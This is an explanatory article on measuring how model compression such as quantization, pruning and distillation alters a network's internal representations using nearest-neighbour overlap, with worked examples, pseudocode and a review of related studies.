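# Using nearest-neighbour comparisons to find out how compression changes a neural network's internal representations

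## What compression changes and why accuracy can miss it

Model compression methods make a trained neural network smaller or reduce the computing resources needed to run it. A large language model consists mostly of billions of numbers, called weights, and much of the time and hardware needed to use it goes to storing those weights and moving them through memory. Engineers reduce these demands by storing the weights with less precision, deleting some of them, or training a smaller network to replace the large one. They then usually compare the compressed model with the original on standard tests. If accuracy has barely changed, they assume that little was lost.

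A test score counts right answers but doesn't show which answers were right or how the network computed them. To learn about the computation, researchers can run the same inputs through the original and compressed networks and check whether inputs that were close together inside the original are still close together inside the compressed one. This requires defining where an input "lies" in a network and what "close" means.

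### Representations and distances

A network processes an input in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, its activations, and passes them on. For one input, this list is a vector with d entries, where d is the width of the layer. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines the representation at that layer as the n by d matrix made by stacking the vectors for n inputs. Row i is the vector for input i, and column j holds the values of one neuron across all the inputs.

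Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two rows, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries. Cosine similarity is the dot product of the rows divided by the product of their lengths, so it depends only on the angle between them. Cosine distance is one minus cosine similarity. The two distances can give the same input different nearest neighbours. For example, three inputs might have the two-dimensional representations A = (3, 4), B = (6, 8) and C = (4, 3). The Euclidean distance is 5 from A to B and about 1.41 from A to C, so C is A's nearest neighbour by Euclidean distance. But the cosine similarity is 1 for A and B, which point in the same direction, and 0.96 for A and C, so B is A's nearest neighbour by cosine distance.

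### How the main methods work

*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) sorts most compression techniques into four groups: quantization, pruning, distillation, and tensor decomposition, which includes low-rank factorization.

Quantization stores weights, and sometimes activations, with fewer bits. Language models commonly use 16 bits per weight, while 4 bits can distinguish only sixteen values. In the standard scheme that Colbert, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *Signed Symmetric Quantization for Few-Bit Integers*, describe, those values are the integers from −8 to 7, multiplied by a scale. Consider a row of six weights:

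0.31, −0.80, 0.07, 0.52, −0.26, 0.03

The largest absolute value is 0.80, and dividing it by 8 gives a scale of 0.1. Dividing every weight by the scale gives 3.1, −8, 0.7, 5.2, −2.6 and 0.3, which round to 3, −8, 1, 5, −3 and 0. The computer stores these integers and the scale. Multiplying them back together yields the weights that the compressed model actually uses:

0.3, −0.8, 0.1, 0.5, −0.3, 0.0

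No weight has moved by more than 0.05, which is half a step. If the largest weight had been +0.80, it would have needed the integer 8, which the grid lacks, so it would have been clipped to 0.7. Such clipping matters a good deal when there are few bits. Colbert and colleagues let the scale be negative, so that the grid's extra value falls on the side of the largest weight. At 2 bits, that change alone cut Llama 3 8B's perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) from 103.1 to 17.8.

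Real rows have thousands of weights, and one outlier would force a coarse scale on all of them, so engineers usually give each small group of weights its own scale. One 4-bit format in llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers, stores a 16-bit scale for every 32 weights, for a total of 4.5 bits per weight. A common alternative spreads the sixteen levels between the smallest and largest weights in the group. The scale is then the range divided by 15, as in *When Flat Minima Fail* (2026), and each group also needs a stored offset. Rounding a finished model's weights without retraining it is called post-training quantization.

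Rounding the weights shifts the representation because each activation is computed from a weighted sum. For an input of six ones, the original row above gives −0.13 and the rounded row gives −0.20. For the input (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0), they give 0.03 and 0.00. The shifts are −0.07 and −0.03, and this difference can change which inputs are nearest neighbours. If every input's representation shifted by the same vector, all Euclidean distances would stay the same.

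Pruning removes parts of the network. Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero anywhere in the network, and sparsity is the fraction removed. The simplest rule drops the weights closest to zero, so at 50% sparsity the example row becomes 0.31, −0.80, 0, 0.52, 0, 0. Ashkboos and colleagues note that this rule degrades large language models too much, and that better methods adjust the surviving weights to compensate. It is also hard to exploit zeros in arbitrary places on hardware, so the 2:4 pattern puts two zeros in every block of four weights. Deleting half the weights tends to do more damage than rounding all of them. Mozaffari (2026), in *Compression Trinity*, reports an average accuracy of 54.61% for the original Llama-2-7B, 53.63% for the best 4-bit version and 48.62% for the best 2:4 version, even though the 4-bit weights take up a quarter of the original space and the 2:4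 weights take up half.

Layer pruning removes whole layers. One method removes a block of consecutive layers, chosen by measuring the angle between the representations on either side of it. A simpler method removes the layers just before the final one, then repairs the model with a short round of further training, which takes 1,000 steps in the procedure that *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders* (2024) summarises. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024), which covers models of 2.7 to 70 billion parameters, reports that keeping the final layer was essential at every pruning size. Layer pruning makes representations harder to compare because some layers of the original model no longer have a counterpart.

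Low-rank factorization replaces a weight matrix W with the product of two thin matrices, L and R. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while L and R with an inner dimension, or rank, of 1,024 have about 8.4 million in total. The rank must be below half the original width to reduce the number of entries. L and R can carry only 1,024 independent directions, so any variation between inputs that W transmitted along other directions is lost. Mozaffari warns that aggressive factorization causes large errors when W uses most of its directions.

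Distillation trains a smaller network, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. *Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (2026) describes the aim as replicating the teacher's behaviour, which leaves the student's internal layers largely unconstrained. Some variants constrain those layers directly. Klabunde and colleagues list a training penalty that trains the student to reproduce the teacher's internal similarities between pairs of inputs. A student trained that way should keep its teacher's neighbours better than most students, since reproducing those similarities is close to preserving neighbours.

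### What an accuracy score leaves out

Suppose the original and the compressed model both answer 90 of 100 test questions correctly. We cannot tell from these scores whether both models miss the same ten questions.

| Both wrong | Both right | Only the original right | Only the compressed right | Different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 10 |
| 5 | 85 | 5 | 5 | 10 to 15 |
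| 0 | 80 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The last column has ranges because two wrong answers to a multiple-choice question can differ from each other. It can never exceed 20, because at least one model is wrong whenever the two give different answers, and they make only twenty errors between them. Prediction disagreement is the share of inputs on which two models give different outputs, regardless of which is right. Klabunde and colleagues explain that it lies between the difference of the two error rates and their sum (or 100%, if the sum is larger). If both models are 99% accurate, they can disagree on at most 2% of inputs, so high accuracy does limit disagreement. At the scores of Mozaffari's Llama-2-7B and its 4-bit version, disagreement could be anything from about 1% to about 92%.

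Accuracy misses these changes because it shifts only by the number of answers that compression fixed minus the number it broke. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) calls these fixed and broken answers flips. They are common even when accuracy stays the same. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) reports 145 test results in which a compressed model had exactly the original's accuracy, and in 128 of them the two models got different items right.

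The measured loss also depends on the test. For Llama-3.1-8B, *UniComp* (2026) reports that the pruning method Wanda kept 83.66% of the original model's performance on knowledge questions but only 40.15% on reasoning, so testing only knowledge would have missed most of the loss.

The inside of a network can change a lot while its answers mostly stay the same. Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, rounded the weights of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, to a 4-bit format. Average accuracy on six tests fell by only 0.43 percentage points, but the final representation of each text position turned by about 12.5 degrees on average. The model scores each candidate for the next token (a word or piece of a word) by taking the dot product of this final vector with a fixed vector for that candidate. In a space with thousands of dimensions,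 a turn in a more or less random direction is nearly perpendicular to any one fixed vector, so it hardly changes the angle between that vector and the representation. Chen and colleagues found that these angles changed by only 0.16 degrees on average. The candidates with the highest scores were also the most stable, because their vectors were already closer in direction to the final representation.

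So the output step absorbs much of the change, which is reassuring for someone who only wants the next token. But the change may matter more to someone who uses the representation itself, for example to search for similar documents or to monitor the model's internal states, because those uses bypass the output step.

### Why matching coordinates often fails

One way to measure internal change is to subtract one representation from the other, coordinate by coordinate, but this is often impossible or gives a meaningless answer. Chen and colleagues could do it because plain rounding leaves each coordinate in its place.

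Compression can change the width of a network's layers. A student usually has narrower layers than its teacher. SliceGPT, the method of Ashkboos and colleagues, deletes entire rows and columns of the weight matrices, so the vectors passing between layers become shorter. We cannot subtract a vector of 3,000 numbers from one of 4,000.

Even when two representations have the same width, their coordinates may not be comparable, because one representation may be rotated relative to the other. Rotating the three points from earlier by 90 degrees moves A = (3, 4) to (−4, 3), B = (6, 8) to (−8, 6) and C = (4, 3) to (−3, 4). Every coordinate has changed, and the cosine similarity between the old A and the new A is zero. Yet A is still 5 from B and 1.41 from C, and all the angles between the points are the same. Rotations preserve distances and angles in any number of dimensions. A rotation is multiplication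 by an orthogonal matrix Q, one for which QQᵀ is the identity, so the dot product of xQ and yQ is xQQᵀyᵀ = xyᵀ. Lengths, distances and angles can all be calculated from dot products, so they don't change either.

Such rotations are possible in practice in language models. Ashkboos and colleagues proved that one can rotate the vectors passing between the blocks of a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, without changing its output. Every weight matrix that writes to those vectors is multiplied by Q and every matrix that reads from them by Qᵀ, so the rotation cancels at each reading. Many transformers also apply a step called RMSNorm between blocks, but this doesn't interfere, because RMSNorm rescales a vector according to its length and a rotation leaves length unchanged. An older step, LayerNorm, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, and *Output-aware Residual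 Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this breaks the symmetry. Ashkboos and colleagues solve this by first folding the subtraction into the neighbouring weights. *QuaRot* (2024) applies the same invariance to 4-bit quantization, rotating the model to remove outliers before rounding. Comparing such a model with its original coordinate by coordinate would show an enormous difference, most of it harmless.

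A 12.5-degree turn alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the inputs kept their neighbours. Every input kept its neighbours if all the vectors turned together, but many may have lost theirs if each vector turned in its own direction.

Comparing inputs with one another removes the difficulty. The analyst measures the distance between every pair of inputs within the original model, does the same within the compressed model, and compares the two sets of distances. For n inputs, each set forms an n by n table, whatever the widths of the layers, and rotating a representation does not change its distances. Nearest-neighbour methods use only the closest entries in each row, whereas centred kernel alignment (CKA), a widely used similarity score, uses the whole table. Both can also detect harmless changes. Stretching one axis alters distances and angles, even though the next layer's weights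 could undo the stretch exactly, so a change of neighbours does not by itself prove that information was lost.

### Three comparisons that look alike

Published work applies these measures to three different situations, and the results are easy to mix up.

One approach is to compare a model with its own compressed version, as Chen and colleagues did. The two networks share a history and receive the same inputs, so any differences between them come from the compression and any retraining that went with it.

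Another kind of compression leaves the network unchanged and shrinks only its outputs. For example, a search engine may store a vector for each of a million documents and round those vectors to save space. Klabunde and colleagues mention a similarity score designed for a problem of this kind, choosing among compressed sets of word vectors. In these cases, the only error comes from rounding the vectors themselves. When engineers round the weights instead, the error passes through dozens of layers, and its final size depends on the network. Chen and colleagues rounded the weights of a trained Qwen3-32B and of a copy with random weights. The rounded weights were almost equally close to the originals in both cases, but the error in the final representation was 5.5 times larger in the random copy. In the trained model, the error that each block added tended to point against the error from earlier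 blocks, so part of it cancelled. Finding that 4-bit copies of stored vectors keep their neighbours is therefore poor evidence that a model with 4-bit weights will do so.

The remaining case compares a large model with a small one trained separately. The two share no weights and may have been trained on different data. Their neighbours can differ because of model size, training data or different random starting weights, and a single comparison cannot separate these causes. Low agreement between a 70-billion-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter one is therefore weak evidence of how quantizing the larger model would affect it.

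Some compressed models fall between these cases. A distilled student learns from its teacher's behaviour but may have none of its weights, and a pruned model becomes less like the original network over long retraining. It helps to know how long such models were trained after compression, because the longer the training, the less of the difference can be attributed to the compression itself.

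## How to compute nearest-neighbour overlap

Neighbour overlap is the share of an input's k nearest neighbours that two representations have in common, averaged over inputs. Computing it for a compressed model and the original requires a fixed set of inputs (the probe set), one layer to read in each model, a distance measure, and a value for k. The inputs don't need labels because the computation doesn't use correct answers.

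### The procedure

Lin and Smith (2019), in *Situating Sentence Embedders with Nearest Neighbor Overlap*, give the method as a short algorithm. Adapted to compression, it looks like this:

```
function neighbour_overlap(original, compressed, probe_set, k):
    R = activations of the original model, one row per input
    S = activations of the compressed model, same inputs, same order
    total = 0
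    for each input i in probe_set:
        A = the k other inputs whose rows in R are closest to row i of R
        B = the k other inputs whose rows in S are closest to row i of S
        total = total + |A ∩ B| / k
    return total / n
```

Here n is the number of inputs and |A ∩ B| is the number of inputs that appear in both A and B. An input that keeps 8 of its 10 nearest neighbours scores 0.8. As a formula, with N(i) for the k nearest neighbours of input i in the original model and N′(i) for those in the compressed model:

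neighbour overlap = (1/n) × Σᵢ |N(i) ∩ N′(i)| / k

A result of 1 means that every input kept all k neighbours, and 0 means that no input kept any. Unrelated representations score k/(n−1) on average, so a small positive value can arise by chance.

The program has to leave each input out of its own list of neighbours. An input is at distance zero from itself, so it would otherwise be its own nearest neighbour in both models, and at k = 1 the overlap would be 1 for any two models. Klabunde and colleagues' definition requires every neighbour to be strictly closer than every non-neighbour, which leaves ties undefined, and ties become more common when the activations themselves have few bits. A program that breaks ties by position in the probe set will tend to pick the same inputs in both models and overstate the agreement. Breaking them at random, separately in each model, avoids this but adds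 some noise.

Most studies find neighbours by cosine similarity, and some use Euclidean distance. Multiplying a whole representation by one positive number does not change the neighbours under either measure. Adding the same vector to every row can change the cosine neighbours but not the Euclidean ones, so the choice of measure matters if compression shifts all the activations in a common direction.

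### Why the value of k matters

Suppose six inputs have one-dimensional representations, so that each is a point on a line. They form two groups far apart, and compression moves one point in each group by a single unit. (The distance here has to be Euclidean, because all positive numbers point in the same direction and have a cosine similarity of 1.)

| Input | Original position | Compressed position | Nearest in original | Nearest in compressed |
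|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | B | B |
| B | 1 | 2 | A | C |
| C | 3 | 3 | B | B |
| D | 100 | 100 | E | E |
| E | 101 | 102 | D | F |
| F | 103 | 103 | E | E |

At k = 1, B and E change neighbour and the other four inputs don't, so the overlap is 4/6, or 0.67. At k = 2, every input's two nearest neighbours are the other two members of its group, both before and after compression, and the overlap is 1. (CKA, which the gap between the groups dominates, stays above 0.999.)

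Both values are correct. Compression changed which inputs are closest to each other within each group, but not which inputs belong to which group. The overlap at k = 1 reflects that change, while the overlap at k = 2 depends only on group membership.

A larger k can also reveal a change that a smaller k misses. For example, we could add a third group, at 210, 211 and 213, to the original six positions. If compression moves only this group, to −90, −89 and −87, the spacing inside each group stays the same, so the overlap is 1 at k = 1 and at k = 2. At k = 3, each list must include one input from outside the group. For A, B and C, this was the input at 100 before compression and is the one at −87 afterwards. The three inputs that moved also get a new outside neighbour, so the overlap falls to 0.78.

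The number of neighbours, k, sets the scale of the changes that the measure can detect. Small values test fine distinctions, and larger ones test how groups lie relative to one another. At k = n−1, where n is the number of inputs in the probe set, every list contains every other input and the overlap is always 1. Whether a given k is small depends on the probe set. Ten neighbours out of 1,000 inputs are the nearest 1%, but if the analyst adds another 9,000 inputs of the same kind, the ten nearest will be much closer. An overlap value is therefore hard to interpret without both k and n.

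### Jaccard overlap and a confusion of names

Many papers divide by something other than k. Jaccard overlap divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of different inputs in the two lists combined. If the lists share m neighbours, the combined list has 2k − m members, because adding the two lengths counts the shared ones twice. For one input:

Jaccard overlap = m / (2k − m)

With k = 10 the two measures compare as follows.

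| Shared neighbours (m) | Neighbour overlap | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

The conversion works for a single input but not for an average. If every input keeps 5 of its 10 neighbours, the average neighbour overlap is 0.50 and the average Jaccard overlap is 0.33. If half the inputs keep all 10 and the other half keep none, both averages are 0.50. A reader who knows just the average neighbour overlap, O, can conclude only that the average Jaccard overlap lies between O/(2 − O) and O.

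The name a paper gives its overlap measure does not reliably identify the formula. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports "k-NN overlap" and cites Lin and Smith, but its equation is the Jaccard one. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) calls its measure "mutual k-NN" and divides by k in the formula, but its table of metrics describes the measure as intersection over union, which is Jaccard. *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024) reports the share of neighbours that changed, so a high number means low agreement.

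Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe another meaning of "mutual nearest neighbours" in *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*. Given two sets of vectors, a vector x from one and a vector y from the other form a mutual pair if y is among the k vectors of its set closest to x, and x is among the k vectors of its set closest to y. This matches items between sets using distances from one set to the other, so the vectors must have the same width and comparable coordinates. Compression can change the width and make the coordinates incomparable. Lu and colleagues list the measure of Huh and colleagues as a variant of this matching, although it uses no distances between the two sets.

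### Variants that use order or distance

Neighbour overlap depends only on which inputs are in each list. Two lists with the same members in the opposite order count as identical. Klabunde and colleagues describe a rank similarity, due to Wang and colleagues, that also depends on the order. If a shared neighbour has rank r in the original list and rank s in the compressed one, with rank 1 for the nearest, it contributes

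2 / ((1 + |r − s|) × (r + s))

The analyst adds these contributions for one input and divides the total by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, the largest sum m shared neighbours can give. In the six-point example at k = 2, B's neighbour list changes from (A, C) to (C, A). Each neighbour contributes 2/(2 × 3), or 1/3, so the total is 2/3, and dividing by 1.5 gives 0.44. E also scores 0.44 and the other four inputs score 1, for an average of 0.81. Rank similarity at k = 2 therefore detects the rearrangement that neighbour overlap misses.

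Rank similarity can be misleading when used alone. If two lists of ten neighbours share only one, and it comes first in both, their rank similarity is 1. Wang and colleagues therefore multiplied rank similarity by the Jaccard overlap. In this example the overlap is 1/19, so the product is about 0.05.

Another variant, second-order cosine similarity, compares the similarity values themselves. Hamilton and colleagues proposed it to trace how words change meaning over time. For each input, the analyst merges the neighbour lists from the original and compressed models, then computes the input's cosine similarity to every member of the merged list in each model. The score is the cosine similarity between the two resulting vectors.

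This makes the score much less sensitive to near-ties. Suppose an input's similarities to P, Q and R are 0.90, 0.71 and 0.70 in the original network, and 0.90, 0.70 and 0.71 after compression. At k = 2, R replaces Q and the neighbour overlap is 0.5, although no similarity changed by more than 0.01. The second-order score is 0.9999. But the score can also be high when the neighbours have changed substantially. If an input's similarities to P and Q go from 0.9 and 0.5 to 0.5 and 0.9, its nearest neighbour changes and the overlap at k = 1 is zero, yet the second-order score is 0.85. Rows of positive numbers tend to point in similar directions, so a value that would be reassuring on another scale may not be reassuring here.

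Huh and colleagues list several more measures. Two compare the ordered neighbour lists as strings, by the number of edits needed to turn one into the other or by the longest sequence that both contain. CKNNA includes only pairs of inputs that are neighbours in both models and weights each pair by its similarities. When k covers the whole probe set, it becomes CKA. Across 78 vision models, most of the measures they tried ranked pairs of models similarly. For an analyst who reports one number per model, plain neighbour overlap is the easiest to interpret. A rank-sensitive score is worth adding if an application depends on the order of search results.

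### Origins in word embeddings

The measure grew out of research on word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector learned from text. Popular training methods such as word2vec start from random vectors, so the coordinates from two runs on the same text don't correspond. Researchers compared each word's neighbours instead. *The Influence of Down-Sampling Strategies on SVD Word Embedding Stability* (Hellrich, Kampe and Hahn, 2018) connects the idea to older work, going back to Salton and Lesk in 1971, that compared thesauri by the most similar words they listed for a given word.

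Hellrich and Hahn (2016), in *Bad Company*, trained word2vec three times with identical settings on English fiction from 1900 to 1904. After one pass through the text, all three runs gave the same nearest neighbour for only 11% of words. After ten passes, the figure was 40%. Other researchers were using such neighbours as evidence of what words meant in a given period, and Hellrich and Hahn doubted that the neighbours were reliable enough for this.

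Antoniak and Mimno (2018), in *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, trained 50 models on random resamples of the same documents. When the documents were opinions from a US appeals court, the ten words closest to "pregnancy" included "viability" and "abortion" in one run and "incarceration" and "visit" in another. For some words, the top-ten lists had no words in common. Rettenmeier (2020), in *Word Embeddings*, repeated each training run at least 128 times and found that scores on standard word-analogy questions could differ by more than 20% in relative terms between models trained the same way.

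In *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018) measured the share of a word's ten nearest neighbours that two sets of embeddings have in common. They list the neighbours of "international" in three runs of word2vec on New York Times arts coverage. The pairs of runs share 4, 3 and 5 words, an average of 40%. *Are Word Embedding Methods Stable and Should We Care About It?* (2021) applies the same formula and averages the results over the whole vocabulary, as in the procedure above.

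With more than two runs there is a further choice to make, because an analyst can average over pairs or count only the neighbours common to all the runs. Hellrich and Hahn did the latter and divided by the length of the list, though they called the result a variant of the Jaccard coefficient. Hellrich and colleagues also required agreement among all runs but divided by the number of different words in all the lists together. In the lists for "international", 2 words appear in all three runs and there are 20 different words in total, so the same data give four quite different values:

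| Definition | Value for "international" |
|---|---|
| Shared words divided by 10, averaged over pairs of runs | 0.40 |
| Jaccard overlap, averaged over pairs of runs | 0.25 |
| Words in all three lists, divided by 10 | 0.20 |
| Words in all three lists, divided by all the different words | 0.10 |

Adding runs can lower but never raise a score that requires agreement among all of them. Studies of compression can avoid this problem by comparing two models at a time, the original and one compressed version, which is also the natural comparison to make.

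High agreement doesn't guarantee quality. One method that Hellrich and colleagues tested involves no randomness, so its runs always agreed perfectly. On a corpus of news text, it answered 47% of one set of analogy questions correctly, while word2vec answered 64% despite an agreement score of only 0.65. Likewise, a compressed model with an overlap of 1 groups inputs as the original did, even if the original grouped them poorly. Whether lost neighbours change a model's outputs is a separate question, which Leszczynski and colleagues later studied for compressed word embeddings.

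### From words to sentences

Lin and Smith applied the method to sentences instead of words and named it nearest neighbour overlap, or N2O. They compared 21 sentence embedders, models or procedures that turn a sentence into a vector. Many of them simply average the vectors of a sentence's words. The sentences came from English news articles published in 2010. In the full news archive, 23% of sentences were exact duplicates of others. They removed the duplicates, which would otherwise have filled places in every embedder's neighbour lists. About 8 million unique sentences remained.

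They drew five samples of 100 opening sentences as queries and searched the whole collection for each query's 50 nearest neighbours by cosine similarity. The overlaps ranged from 0.04 to 0.62, or from 2 to 31 shared neighbours out of 50. Because the collection is so large, even 0.04 is thousands of times the overlap expected by chance. But the two embedders with the highest overlap still disagreed about more than a third of the neighbours.

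Some of the pairs were ELMo models that differed only in size or only in training text. ELMo is a 2018 language model that gives a word different vectors in different sentences. A small and a large ELMo trained on the same text had an overlap of 0.42, and two large ones trained on different text had an overlap of 0.55. A pair that differed in both size and text had an overlap of 0.38. For ELMo, changing the size therefore changed the neighbours more than changing the text did, though three pairs are limited evidence.

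Overlap also depended on how the vectors were extracted from a model. For the language model BERT, Lin and Smith tried both the average over all the words and the vector of a special marker at the start of the sentence. The marker vectors had little overlap with other embedders, while the averages overlapped more, especially with ELMo. An analyst should therefore extract vectors from the original and compressed models in the same way, or part of the difference will come from the extraction method.

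Lin and Smith ran a separate test of whether the neighbours were any good. For each of 75 sentences, they added a known paraphrase to the collection and checked whether it was the nearest neighbour. The paraphrase came first for 67 sentences with the best embedder, a large ELMo. It came first for only 19 with the marker vector from a version of BERT trained further on a language-inference task, although that model answered 84% of the inference questions correctly.

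They also varied k from 5 to 50 in steps of 5 and ranked all pairs of embedders by overlap at each value. The rankings hardly changed. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, averaged 0.996 between rankings at different values of k and never fell below 0.986. Different samples of queries also gave nearly the same ranking, with an average correlation of 0.994. For a given pair of embedders, the overlap had a standard deviation of about 0.011 across samples of 100 queries.

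These embedders were very different, which makes a stable ranking easier to get. Two compressed versions of one model might have overlaps of 0.93 and 0.94 with the original, and their order could easily depend on k or on the choice of queries. The evidence from other studies about k is mixed. Wendlandt and colleagues got about the same stability with 10 neighbours as with 100, but in *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding*, most of the variation between word2vec runs was within the first 20 neighbours. Huh and colleagues, who used CKNNA to compare language models with vision models, found a clear trend at small k that became less conclusive at large k. Computing the overlap at several values of k takes almost no extra computation, since the list of the 50 nearest neighbours already contains the shorter lists.

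### The cost of finding neighbours

Exact search compares every query with every other input. For a probe set of 10,000 inputs and a layer 4,096 wide, there are about 50 million pairs, and each takes 4,096 multiplications. The total is about 200 billion multiplications per model, which a modern graphics processor can do in under a second. The number of multiplications grows with the square of the number of inputs, so ten times as many inputs take a hundred times as long. Memory use can grow more slowly, because the program can process the queries in batches and keep only the k best matches for each.

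Once Lin and Smith had computed the vectors for 8 million sentences, exact search for a batch of 100 queries took 30 seconds to a minute on two 12-core processors. At that rate, using every sentence as a query would have taken four to eight weeks for each embedder.

Approximate search is the usual alternative for large collections. The program builds an index, such as a graph that links nearby inputs, and then examines only a small part of the collection for each query. In preliminary trials, Lin and Smith recovered about 96% of the true neighbours this way and got similar rankings of embedders. The searches took 0.25 to 5 seconds per query, which is not clearly faster than their exact search, which works out to 0.3 to 0.6 seconds per query in batches.

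Missing 4% of neighbours is harmless when the overlaps range from 0.04 to 0.62, but it can matter a great deal when studying compression. If two searches each miss 4% of the true neighbours independently, even identical representations will appear to share only about 92% of them, and an analyst could mistake the shortfall for damage from compression. Exact search avoids the problem and takes little compute for probe sets of up to tens of thousands of inputs. For larger collections, Lin and Smith recommend tuning the approximate search on a small held-out set of queries. The analyst can also measure how much overlap is lost to the search alone by building two separate indexes for the original model and comparing their results.

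## Choosing inputs, layers and baselines

The overlap score for a compressed model depends on the inputs, the layers and how the vectors are prepared, so two correct measurements of the same model can give quite different results. Interpreting a score also requires a baseline, because an overlap of 0.85 could be a serious loss or about what a harmless change would produce.

### The probe set

A probe set reveals a change only if its inputs activate the part of the model that changed. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google, with a version further trained to follow instructions. On web text, the two had similar neighbours at every depth. On prompts from IFEval, a test of instruction following, the overlap was much lower in the later layers. With web text alone, the extra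 training would have seemed to change very little. Similarly, a compressed model might keep its neighbours on English news but lose them on computer code, so the probe set should resemble the inputs the model will receive in use.

With some inputs, models agree on nearest neighbours for trivial reasons. Wolfram and Schein also tried 2,048 random strings of letters, digits and punctuation. The early and late layers of different models often agreed on the neighbours, because these layers tended to match strings by their last few characters. For example, the neighbours of a string ending in "Uc" also ended in "Uc". A compressed model could therefore score well on these strings even if it had lost finer distinctions.

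Duplicates inflate the score too. Two identical texts normally get identical vectors, so each is the other's nearest neighbour before and after compression. If every text appears three times, its two copies always fill two of its ten nearest-neighbour places, so the overlap at k = 10 cannot fall below 0.2. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found the caption "coat of arms" 2,716 times in a collection of images from Wikipedia. They removed repeated captions and images whose digital fingerprints nearly matched. Some near-duplicates remained, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels differently. In the examples they show from their largest collections, most of the remaining agreement between models comes from these near-duplicates.

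Density, or how closely the inputs crowd together, is harder to control. Koepke and colleagues ran photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes, through an image model, and ran 500-word captions of the same photographs through a language model. They then checked whether each photograph had the same neighbours as its caption. They kept the same 1,000 queries, one per class, and enlarged the pool of possible neighbours from 1 image per class to 49. With the models, queries and k fixed, the overlap fell as the pool became denser. CKA held steady, and so did representational similarity analysis (RSA), the rank correlation between the two models' lists of pairwise distances.

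With other captioned images, the overlap at k = 10 fell from 0.135 in a pool of 1,024 to 0.008 in a pool of 15 million. Koepke and colleagues illustrate the reason with a picture of a car. In a small pool, there may be only one other car, which is the nearest neighbour in both models. In a large pool, the nearest neighbour in the image model can be a car in the same pose, while in the language model it is a caption about the same make of car.

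Researchers disagree about how to interpret the fall in neighbour overlap as the pool grows. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) treats it as a property of the statistic, which decreases in a denser pool even if the relation between the models stays the same. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) attributes it at least partly to the finer scale of the comparison. Koepke and colleagues think the models really do differ in fine detail, because overlap falls much less between models of the same kind. For example, the overlap between two sizes of the language model OpenLlama stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 at k = 1 as the pool grew to a million. These views are largely compatible, since a denser pool tests finer distinctions and some pairs of models match only on coarse ones.

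A model and its compressed copy should behave more like the two OpenLlamas than like an image model and a language model. But as the pool grew, the overlap sometimes fell by up to half even between models of the same kind.

Koepke and colleagues kept the overlap stable by adjusting the neighbourhood to the density of the pool. The simpler method sets k = n/100, so that k grows with the pool size n. The other gives each query a fixed radius. In each model separately, the analyst finds the query's similarity to, for example, its tenth-nearest fellow query and uses that value as a cut-off. Every item in the pool that is at least as similar counts as a neighbour. The lists then grow with the pool, and because the two models' lists can differ in length, the score is their Jaccard overlap.

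Both remedies lose detail. The ImageNet pool has 49 images per class and 49,000 in total, so k = n/100 gives 490 neighbours, as many images as ten whole classes. Scrambling the order of images within every class would hardly change that score. For studying compression, it is better to use the same probe set for all versions of the model and report the overlap at both a small fixed k and k = n/100.

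The mix of inputs matters as well as their number. Koepke and colleagues compared pairs of image models on ImageNet and found neighbour overlaps of 0.48 to 0.68 with one image per class, but 0.73 to 0.82 with twenty. When an image has nineteen others from its class in the set, they make up most of its nearest neighbours in every model. A probe set made of tight, obvious groups will therefore make compression seem to change the representations less than a varied set would.

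### Which layers to compare

A text's nearest neighbours change a good deal between layers of the same model. Wolfram and Schein measured neighbour overlap between layers of 24 language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using 2,048 web texts and k = 10. For one text, about ice climbing, none of the ten nearest neighbours at layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B were among the ten at layer 30. But Llama's layer 10 shared seven neighbours with layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, a model from a different company, and its layer 30 shared six with Gemma's layer 40. For every pair of models, layers at similar relative depths shared more neighbours on average than other layers did.

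An analyst who compares the wrong layers can mistake a difference in depth for damage from compression. Quantization and pruning individual weights don't change the number of layers, so layer 10 of the compressed model corresponds to layer 10 of the original.

If engineers have deleted whole layers, the analyst should match the surviving layers by their original numbers. Suppose a 32-layer model loses layers 21 to 28. Without retraining, layers 1 to 20 still produce exactly the same vectors as in the original, so their overlap is 1. Layer 21 of the short model is the old layer 29, so it should be compared with layer 29 of the original. Comparing layer 20 of the short model with layer 28 of the original shows how far the deletion changed the input to the old layer 29, because both feed into that layer. Matching by relative depth would wrongly pair layer 18 of the short model with layer 24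 of the original, although layer 18 is an exact copy of the original layer 18.

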